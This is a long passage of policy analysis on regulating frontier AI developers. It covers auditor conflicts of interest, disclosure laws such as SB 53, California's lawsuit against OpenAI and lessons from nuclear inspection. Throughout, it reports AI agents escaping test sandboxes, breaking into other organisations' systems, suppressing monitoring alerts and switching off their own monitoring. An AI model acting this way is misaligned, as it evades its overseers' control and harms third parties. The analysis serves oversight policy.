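| White House Accord | Only by voluntary promise | Nobody | The developer, presumably |

### What the auditor loses by being honest

In nearly every row of the table, the company chooses and pays the organisation that judges it. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the labs will keep working with them. METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. If so, the pressure on METR comes from its need for access, and changing who pays would not remove it.

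A little arithmetic shows how strong the pressure could be for an auditor that does live on fees. Suppose Tarn's auditor discovers that the company switched off a model's monitoring for nine days. If it reports this, Tarn may hire someone else next year. If it keeps quiet, it keeps Tarn's business but may lose its licence, and then it loses every client. For an auditor that cares only about money and whose clients are all worth the same, honesty pays when

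q × N > h

Here N is the number of clients, q is the chance that the government discovers the omission and revokes the licence, and h is the chance that an honest report loses the client. If Tarn is certain to dismiss an honest auditor, an auditor with six clients will be honest only if q is above 17%, and one with two clients only if q is above 50%. An auditor whose only client is Tarn never gains by being honest, because losing its licence would be no worse than losing Tarn.

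This is a problem for the argument from competition. Perhaps ten companies build frontier models, and if five auditors share them equally, each has only two clients. More auditors may well produce better tests, but each auditor then depends more on each client. The calculation leaves out professional pride, lawsuits and any work the auditor does in other industries, all of which favour honesty. It also leaves out the chance that other developers hear about the honest report and avoid the auditor too.

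SB 813 and SB 315 both forbid developers from tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result. This stops the crudest form of bribery but has little effect on h, because Tarn can pay the full fee and then not renew the contract.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on this conflict comes from Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes an experiment there by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, separate from their study of the state's pollution inspections. Since the 1990s, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and sent reports to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, as a developer will in Illinois.

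The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, picked at random, continued under the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a common pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of the sites and repeated the measurements.
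- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate when compared with the repeat measurements.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from truthful reports.

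In the formula, random assignment and the common pool bring h close to zero, because an honest auditor no longer risks losing work. Even a small chance of discovery then makes honesty the more profitable choice, and the repeat measurements raise that chance. But the economists introduced the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed, and a government that copies only one of them shouldn't expect the full effect.

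Making the auditors honest significantly reduced emissions, while doubling the number of inspections in the other Gujarat experiment did not. This suggests that a government may gain more from fixing auditors' incentives than from ordering more audits, although the two experiments also differed in other ways.

### The certificate that missed the wrong silicone

An auditor can also fail without lying. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. To sell them in the European Union, it needed a certificate from a "notified body", a private organisation that a government had approved to issue one. The manufacturer chose which body to use and paid it, so the system closely resembled a regulatory market. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997.

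For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the evidence. According to the EU Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. Records of silicone purchases might well have exposed the fraud. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then roughly 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. The company's founder went to prison for fraud.

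PIP deceived TÜV, which had largely limited itself to the quality-system review it was paid to do. The Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, though they had to act on signs that a product might not comply. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021. A more suspicious notified body would have cost PIP more money and caused it more trouble, and PIP could have switched to another.

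The equivalent for AI would be an auditor that reads Tarn's safety framework and interviews its managers but never looks at the logs. If Tarn knows the date of the visit, it can switch its monitoring on the day before. The Illinois law gives auditors access to what they reasonably need, which is more than TÜV asked for, but it doesn't require them to arrive unannounced or rerun any tests. After the scandal, the EU changed its rules to require notified bodies to visit each manufacturer of such devices unannounced at least once every five years.

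### Which proposals adopt the remedies

Only California's November report discusses any form of random assignment, suggesting that the state consider choosing the auditor. Hadfield's involvement in the report is notable because her original model relies on companies choosing the regulator they prefer. Officials should select auditors by lot or by a published rule, since an official with a free choice could favour the industry's friends or its enemies.

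None of the three state laws creates a common pool for paying auditors. The November report recommends a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing project called CalCompute, so companies would apparently go on paying auditors directly. Direct payment matters less if the state chooses the auditor and fixes the fee, because Tarn then can't use the money to reward or punish an auditor.

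The state laws don't provide for routine re-checks either. California at least requires evidence to be kept for ten years, which allows the state to investigate a complaint properly. In Illinois, officials would have to start from a report that Tarn itself had redacted. Giving them the right to see the full report in confidence would be an easy improvement.

No version pays auditors for accuracy. A state could try this by adding a publicly funded bonus when a repeat test confirms an auditor's findings. The bonus would be consistent with the purpose of the bans on paying by result, because it would depend on accuracy and would not come from the developer.

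The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the threat of losing a licence. Fathom praises the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves inadequate in practice, but also wants the government to have more ways to push companies to fix weaknesses early. Under the formula, revocation works only if the government has a good chance of detecting a verifier's failure, so the bill needs routine re-checks at least as much as the state laws do.

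### Ten developers and a handful of auditors

An AI test is in one respect easier to re-check than a pollution reading, because a second team can run the same test on exactly the same weights, whereas a chimney's emissions change from day to day. But the result also depends on the testers' effort and skill. If Tarn's auditor gets the model to break into 3 of 20 practice networks and a second team with better tools gets it to break into 9, the auditor may have been honest but less skilled. Officials would have to compare many results before accusing anyone of lying. They would also need staff or contractors who can run such tests, though far fewer than if they tested every model themselves.

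Random assignment is harder with so few organisations. Some auditors will lack the skills for a particular test or have former Tarn employees on the team, and excluding them might leave only two to choose from. Random assignment would still help, because Tarn couldn't reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. It also weakens the competition that Hadfield and Clark value, because a better auditor no longer wins customers from a worse one. The state could restore some of that competition by giving more assignments to auditors whose findings hold up when re-checked, so that auditors compete on accuracy.

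The threat to revoke a licence is also less believable when there are few auditors. If only three can test a model's hacking abilities and the state revokes one auditor's licence, the other two must each take on 50% more work, which may delay releases. Officials who foresee this will hesitate, much as they would before banning a popular model. They could give themselves milder options, such as suspending an auditor from one kind of test, barring the individual who signed a false report, or making the auditor repeat the work at its own expense.

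## The case for disclosure duties and lawsuits without a licence

Licensing agencies, supervisors and licensed auditors all depend on officials who can tell a good safety test from a bad one. Many opponents of licensing doubt that governments will ever have enough of them. They would let Tarn release a model whenever it likes, but require it to publish how it handles safety, and leave the courts to deal with it if it lies, breaks its promises or hurts someone.

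Tarn's engineers know more about its models than an official could learn from an application. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that people on the spot hold much of the useful knowledge, and that no central authority can gather it in time. The summer's break-ins fit his argument. A licensing official would surely have asked whether the test environments were cut off from the internet, and OpenAI and Anthropic would probably both have said yes in good faith. OpenAI's agents got out through an internal service for downloading software, which few outsiders would have thought to ask about. A court doesn't have to predict the escape route, because it can judge afterwards whether the company was careful enough.

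California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, took a similar view in 2025, when he and his Delaware counterpart pressed OpenAI to make ChatGPT safer for teenagers. "We leave it to them for the how," he said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025), adding that his office cared about the outcome. Opponents of licensing would also have the state set the outcome and let the company choose the method, though Bonta wasn't arguing against licences.

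Rules written early also become outdated quickly. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 licensing framework used GPT-4 as its example of a model that would need a licence. Companies now give away more capable models, so a law built around GPT-4 would already need rewriting. Tarn can revise its own safety plan in an afternoon, although it can weaken the plan just as quickly.

A licence also delays every release to stop a few. If one release in twenty is reckless, an agency holds up nineteen sound models to catch it. At Tarn's figure of $1.1 billion for each eight-week review, those nineteen delays cost about $21 billion in profit. A lawsuit against the reckless developer costs the others nothing. By this rough measure, licensing is worthwhile only if a reckless release would do more than $21 billion of damage on average and the review would catch it. A catastrophe could plausibly do that much damage,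 but any damage known so far is far smaller.

Some critics think licensing would fail to achieve its own aims. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that training keeps getting cheaper, so officials would have to control more and more developers. They preferred to strengthen the defences of likely targets. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have made a related argument, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. They compare AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, which made driving safer without stopping people from driving. Drivers need licences, which weakens the comparison as a case against licensing. But American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator tests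 some of them afterwards and can order recalls, which is close to what opponents of AI licensing want.

### What California and New York make developers publish

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and earned over $500 million in the preceding year. Each must publish two kinds of document:

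- A safety framework, which explains how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, how it protects its weights and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. The company has to review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.
- A report on each new frontier model, which describes its intended uses and restrictions, summarises the company's risk assessments and explains how far outsiders took part in them.

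The company may remove trade secrets and security details. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical incidents and, normally every three months, summaries of the risks from internal use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, the office will publish annual reports from 2027 that combine and anonymise the incidents. Anonymity protects companies that report candidly, but customers won't be able to tell from the reports which developer repeatedly loses control of its models. The law also strengthens protection for employees who report violations.

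New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and require developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this prohibition, so the law now requires developers to disclose information rather than meet a standard.

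Even disclosure has opponents. The Los Angeles Times quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, as complaining that SB 53 would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". Loss of control could fairly be called hypothetical in 2025, but the objection is weaker after the summer of 2026.

### How a broken promise becomes a violation

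Neither state tells Tarn which tests to run. But if Tarn promises in its framework to run a two-week hacking test before every release, skipping the test violates the law even if the model never harms anyone. If Tarn then publishes a report implying that it ran the test, the false statement is another violation. In California, Tarn has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but not if its managers knew about the skipped test. The state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which in California is at most $1 million per violation.

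The obvious weakness is that Tarn writes its own promises. A court can easily decide whether Tarn ran "a two-week hacking test before every release", but would struggle to decide whether it tested "where appropriate". Each successful lawsuit therefore gives other developers another reason to choose vague wording. The laws limit this by listing topics that every framework must cover, so Tarn can't leave out catastrophic risk altogether. But they don't set a minimum amount of testing, so the Attorney General can do little about a company that follows a framework promising almost nothing.

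### Why Newsom vetoed the stricter bill

California nearly adopted a law with minimum standards, Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down completely and, later, a yearly independent audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No official would have had to approve a release, so this was not a licence, but a court could have found Tarn's precautions inadequate even if Tarn had kept every promise.

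Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and would impose strict standards on even basic functions of a large model. He wanted adaptable rules based on evidence. The Los Angeles Times reports that he then convened a group of experts whose work became the basis for SB 53.

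The argument about small models seems odd in hindsight, because SB 53 also applies mainly to the largest developers, and the summer's incidents involved some of the most advanced models. Newsom's concern about evidence is more convincing. In 2024 nobody could say with much confidence which precautions against a model's escape were reasonable, but a court applying SB 1047 would have had to decide. Politics may also have mattered, as OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, though Elon Musk and several prominent AI researchers supported it.

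### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes this as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

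The California Attorney General brings one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, failed to follow its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The state also claims that OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems without permission, including non-public parts of Australian government websites in June.

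Under this law, a business practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so Bonta doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to lie. OpenAI could reply that a word like "robust" is an opinion, or that its statements were true of most tests. The outcome may depend on how specific the statements were. A claim of constant oversight would be easier to disprove than a claim to take safety seriously, especially since OpenAI had left its software for checking models' reasoning switched off during the tests behind the Hugging Face attack.

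The other claim, which does not depend on a broken promise, is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river or blocking a road. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the potential harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The state will have to show that the conduct affected a considerable number of people. That will be difficult if the judge considers only Hugging Face, but easier if the judge counts the risk to everyone with a connected computer.

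The complaint uses the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported as evidence that the attack was not an isolated accident. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial. The state says it can't tell, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

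California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law, make its testing and development safe, restore money, give up profits and pay penalties. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

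The complaint that California singled out OpenAI is probably a weak legal defence, since a company can't usually excuse its conduct by pointing to its competitors. But it is fair to ask why the state hasn't sued Anthropic, whose models also broke into other organisations' systems. Possible reasons are that the Hugging Face attack was much larger and that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. No court has ruled on either claim.

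### Why the state may have relied on general law

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance provision, but not SB 53. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. We can only infer why Bonta built the case around general law, but several reasons seem likely.

SB 53 is a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack, because nothing suggests that the attack came near the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The state could sue OpenAI for breaching its published framework, but it would have to identify the broken promise and prove the breach from internal records, which Bonta says OpenAI is withholding. The Unfair Competition Law covers any misleading statement to the public, including one in a blog post.

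SB 53's penalty section allows only fines, while the Unfair Competition Law also lets a judge order a company to change its behaviour. If Bonta had mainly wanted money, SB 53 would have looked more attractive, because its maximum fine per violation is 400 times that of the Unfair Competition Law. In theory, 80 violations of SB 53 could cost OpenAI $80 million.

Cases based on a state's general law against deceptive business practices may also have a better chance of surviving a federal AI law, because Congress is more likely to override a state's AI statute than that whole body of law. Courts have decades of experience with unfair competition, but none of the cases so far has tested SB 53.

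### Eighty violations at $2,500

California requests up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 for the two OpenAI entities, which is what OpenAI earns in three minutes at $70 billion a year.

A court could count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The total was so high because the courts counted each marketing communication as a violation, rather than each misleading claim. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. That seems very unlikely, since few ChatGPT users read about OpenAI's sandboxes.

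Unless the court counts this way, an order to change behaviour and the surrender of profits matter far more than the penalties. On Tarn's figures, the profit from releasing a model one week early is $135 million, or 675 times $200,000. But California would have to show how much OpenAI earned by testing carelessly, and OpenAI never planned to sell the main model used in the attack. The state could argue that weak safeguards saved money and sped up the development of later products, though any estimate of those gains would be highly speculative.

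### The Federal Trade Commission

An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It usually negotiates an order in which the company accepts specific duties, and can then seek large penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated it. An order can therefore turn a vague public promise into a precise one that is expensive to break. But seven years passed between Facebook's order and its payment, and a frontier developer could release many generations of models in that time.

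### Can a court prevent the next incident?

The main objection to relying on lawsuits is that courts act only after the harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains when this matters. Lawsuits work well when companies understand the risks better than officials do, which supports the opponents of licensing, but they work badly when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause or probably wouldn't be sued.

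Both of those problems arise at the frontier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four non-profits filed on 12 November, cites a warning that Anthropic gave investors that week. Anthropic said a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the risk. Companies can also avoid lawsuits by keeping quiet. Reuters reports that AI firms often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

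Courts can also be extremely slow to resolve a suit once it is filed. California filed its suit 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, faster than the European Commission. But the best-known Californian nuisance case of recent decades, against former makers of lead paint, began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019.

Supporters of lawsuits reply that a judge can issue an injunction before the next disaster. The injunction could require OpenAI to monitor all its tests, isolate them properly and report every escape to the state within 72 hours. A preliminary injunction can take effect before a trial if the state shows that it will probably win and that waiting would do serious harm.

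OpenAI will presumably argue that it has already fixed the problem, which would make an injunction unnecessary. California has some good evidence against that claim. According to the Associated Press, the complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later the company published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

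Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI is an early test of how fast a judge will act. The state's Attorney General sued in June, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children. The state also alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. In September it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI said after the filing that it had already paused training of its most capable models, so the delay may have done little harm in this case.

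If Florida's judge agrees, OpenAI will in effect need a licence, with a court deciding what counts as adequate oversight. That is a problem for people who oppose licensing on the grounds that officials know too little, since a judge usually knows less about AI than a specialised agency would. It would be less of a problem if the judge held OpenAI to safeguards it had already promised, or appointed an expert to check them. The non-profits go much further, seeking an order to stop five companies from developing more advanced models. They may never get a ruling on the merits, because private parties can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the conduct they are challenging.

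An injunction against OpenAI would also leave its competitors free to test carelessly until somebody sued them too. Pusateri told reporters after Florida's filing that OpenAI wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". That request is reasonable, but it supports general safety standards, which neither SB 53 nor a lawsuit against one developer provides.

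## Can a regulator find violations in time? Evidence from nuclear power

Penalties, licences, audits and lawsuits all fail if nobody with the power to act knows about a violation. In the AI incidents of summer 2026, officials learned what had happened from the companies involved. Nuclear regulators have worked on detecting violations for half a century, with far better access than the AI Office, which until August needed developers' permission to test their models. The nuclear regulators' record is a reasonable guide to the best an AI regulator could hope for.

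### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial reactors in the United States. It stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, who watch maintenance work, question staff and read the operator's reports. Specialists from regional offices also visit to inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection.

Inspectors see only a sample of what happens at a nuclear plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, estimates that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission audits about 5% of activities. If inspectors choose those activities at random, they have a 5% chance of seeing a fault that shows up in only one activity and a 79% chance of seeing one that shows up in 30. Sampling is therefore much better at catching slow or repeated faults than brief ones, provided that inspectors recognise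 what they see.

An inspector who notices a problem asks whether the operator could have foreseen and prevented it, and whether it is more than minor. If so, it becomes a "finding", and the NRC gives it a colour: green for very low safety significance, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high. The NRC also colours performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, using data from the operators that inspectors then check. This system, the Reactor Oversight Process, dates from 2000. Before that, inspectors had told congressional auditors that they couldn't easily distinguish a safe plant from an unsafe one, according to a 1997 report quoted in EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*

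The colours determine how much extra inspection a reactor gets. *Nuclear Power* (2013), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sets out the table that the NRC used. A "cornerstone" is one of seven areas of safety, such as emergency preparedness.

| Results for the reactor | What the NRC does |
|---|---|
| All green | Carries out only the baseline inspections that every plant gets |
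| One white, or two whites in different cornerstones | Checks that the operator has fixed the problem and its causes |
| Two whites in one cornerstone, any three whites, or one yellow | Investigates for itself how far the problem extends |
| Several yellows, one red, or a cornerstone that stays degraded for five quarters | Sends a team, sometimes for months, to decide whether the reactor can keep running |
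| The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance of safety | Orders the operator to change or stop its activities, or revokes the licence |

The NRC's system resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but the NRC has fixed most of the steps in advance, so operators know what a second white finding will bring. The system is expensive. In 2012 the NRC spent about $800 million on licensing and regulating roughly 100 commercial reactors. That is $8 million per reactor, about what OpenAI earns in an hour. The industry paid most of the total in fees.

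### Fewer inspections since 2025

The NRC has recently decided that it can oversee reactors with much less inspection. In 2025 it told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of samples for each procedure, as Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains, and in March 2026 the commissioners approved deeper cuts. Together with reductions in security inspections, the March cuts lower baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The resident inspectors will stay, but specialists will visit less often. Engineering inspections will fall from 280 hours a year to 175 hours every three years, or about 58 a year, a cut of 79%.

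Findings will also have milder consequences. Several white findings no longer combine to move a reactor from the second row of the table to the third. A white finding that the operator discovered itself no longer counts in the table, although inspectors still check the repair. This is a sensible way to encourage operators to report their own faults. In June the NRC added numerical thresholds for deciding whether a problem is more than minor (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). The agency expects to record fewer green findings as a result.

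The NRC justifies the cuts by pointing to better industry performance since 2000 and to inspections that found very little. But inspections may find little because operators comply when they expect to be inspected, in which case violations could rise after the cuts. An NRC employee told Nilsen (2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*) that inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants themselves had missed. A lack of findings also can't explain the cut to reviews of how plants identify and fix their own problems. Those reviews had produced more findings than any other procedure, yet the NRC will now send two people every three years instead of four every two years.

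The agency is also losing experienced people. It lost a net of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to GAO's September 2026 report *Nuclear Power*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the most senior people had left and that "interns and fellows" would replace them (FedScoop, *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*).

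### Violations that no inspector records

It matters who does the inspecting, because records contain only the violations that somebody noticed. In simplified form,

recorded violations = V × d

where V is the number of violations at the plant and d is the share that the inspector detects.

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than a thousand NRC inspections to estimate the two parts separately. The method relies on the idea that the plant mainly determines V, while the inspector determines d. If two inspectors visit similar plants, and one records four violations per visit while the other records two, the second probably detects about half as much as the first. This comparison doesn't show whether the first inspector finds everything, so estimates of the total number of violations depend on further assumptions. Feinstein also allowed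 for violations that persist from one inspection to the next, because a fault found today may have been missed last time.

Feinstein found that detection rates varied considerably among inspectors. This makes it risky to rank companies by the number of violations inspectors record. If two companies each have eight recorded violations, but one company's inspector detects 80% of violations and the other's detects 40%, the first company has 10 violations and the second has 20.

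The problem remained in 2013, when GAO found that the NRC region with the fewest reactors and inspection hours had recorded the most low-level findings. Regions differed less in serious findings, but a regulator needs the minor ones as early warnings. Staff assignment may contribute to these differences. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that less experienced inspectors tend to work at plants far from regional offices. The measured effect of doubling inspectors' experience was small, though, at 0.3 percentage points in emergency training scores.

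### Peach Bottom: a tip and a shutdown

In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC concluded that for at least five months operators and supervisors had at times slept or neglected their duties, especially on the night shift. On 31 March, about a week after the tip, it ordered the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut the plant down. There had been no accident, and the NRC didn't have to show that one was close. The first reactor restarted only in 1989, after the company had changed its management and retrained its operators.

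The NRC's response worked better than its inspections, since resident inspectors had been at Peach Bottom throughout those five months. Inspectors who mostly work during the day see little of what happens at night, and operators are likely to stay awake when an inspector is in the room. The NRC succeeded because somebody reported the problem, officials believed the report, and they had the power to act at once. It later fined the company $1.25 million, a trivial amount compared with two years of lost electricity sales.

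### Davis-Besse: rust that everyone could see

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick and not designed for the purpose, still held back the high-pressure water inside.

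The leak had lasted several years and left plenty of evidence. *Nuclear Inspections* (Lochbaum, 2014) describes a photograph from the spring of 2000 showing streams of rust running down from the lid. Airborne rust also clogged the filters of radiation monitors, so workers had to replace them far more often than normal. Resident inspectors were at the plant and had access to its records, but neither they nor their managers understood what the signs meant. The plant continued to get good ratings, partly because the rules allowed up to one gallon of unexplained leakage a minute and this leak stayed well below that.

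Officials then came close to finding the hole but agreed to delay the inspection. In August 2001, after cracks appeared in similar nozzles at another plant, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but settled for a shutdown in mid-February. The agency's Inspector General later concluded that the wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced this decision. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections. It paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and another $28 million to avoid prosecution.

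More inspectors might not have helped, because the main failure was in interpreting the evidence, followed by reluctance to act on it. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in May, when they saw the agents' message board and didn't realise its significance. After Davis-Besse, an NRC task force made 51 recommendations. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #53* counts only four that considered whether safety standards should be stricter, including one to look at requiring equipment that detects smaller leaks.

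### Pressure from other operators

American nuclear companies also inspect one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many of them from other plants, to evaluate and rate each plant. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with chief executives, who don't want to look bad in front of their peers. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

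Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why nuclear companies accept scrutiny from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each has a stake in how the others behave. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. After the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed it, INPO's president sent Philadelphia Electric's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and its two top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better after the shutdown. INPO's evaluators also missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant, as NRC officials did, so people with excellent technical knowledge can overlook the same signs as officials.

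Frontier developers share a similar interest, since the summer's break-ins led to proposals that would restrict all of them. But most American electricity companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing another company how they ran a plant. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and a visiting team from one could learn a lot about the other's next model. An AI version of INPO would probably need permanent staff who couldn't return to a competitor for some time.

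### Fukushima and capture

Regulators can also know about a hazard and fail to act on it. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made in its 2012 report. It found that both the regulator and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, relied on the industry for expertise and let companies put off improvements, which the commission described as regulatory capture.

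Critics have long seen milder versions of this in the United States. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, cites a 1993 Inspector General's report in which NRC inspectors said they had been "dissuaded from finding violations". The current worry is pressure from politicians. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. Nilsen also reports that the White House budget office can now review and approve the agency's reactor safety rules. A government that sees AI as a race with China could put similar pressure on an AI agency, and better detection would achieve little if officials had to ignore what they found.

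### What AI developers have to report

Nuclear operators must report dangerous conditions even if nobody has come to harm. If a plant's main safety barriers are seriously degraded, for example, the operator has eight hours to notify the NRC. California's SB 53 mostly requires reports only after deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. The one broader exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. Even then, the developer must report the deception only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's internal agents that could suppress monitoring alerts might qualify, but a company's lawyers could dispute nearly every part of that definition.

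Like the leakage limit at Davis-Besse, SB 53's reporting threshold is too high to catch the early signs of a serious failure. A better list of reportable incidents would include an AI agent reaching the internet without permission, entering someone else's computer or switching off its monitoring. Governor Newsom's experts recommended in November that California widen its reporting duty and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters.

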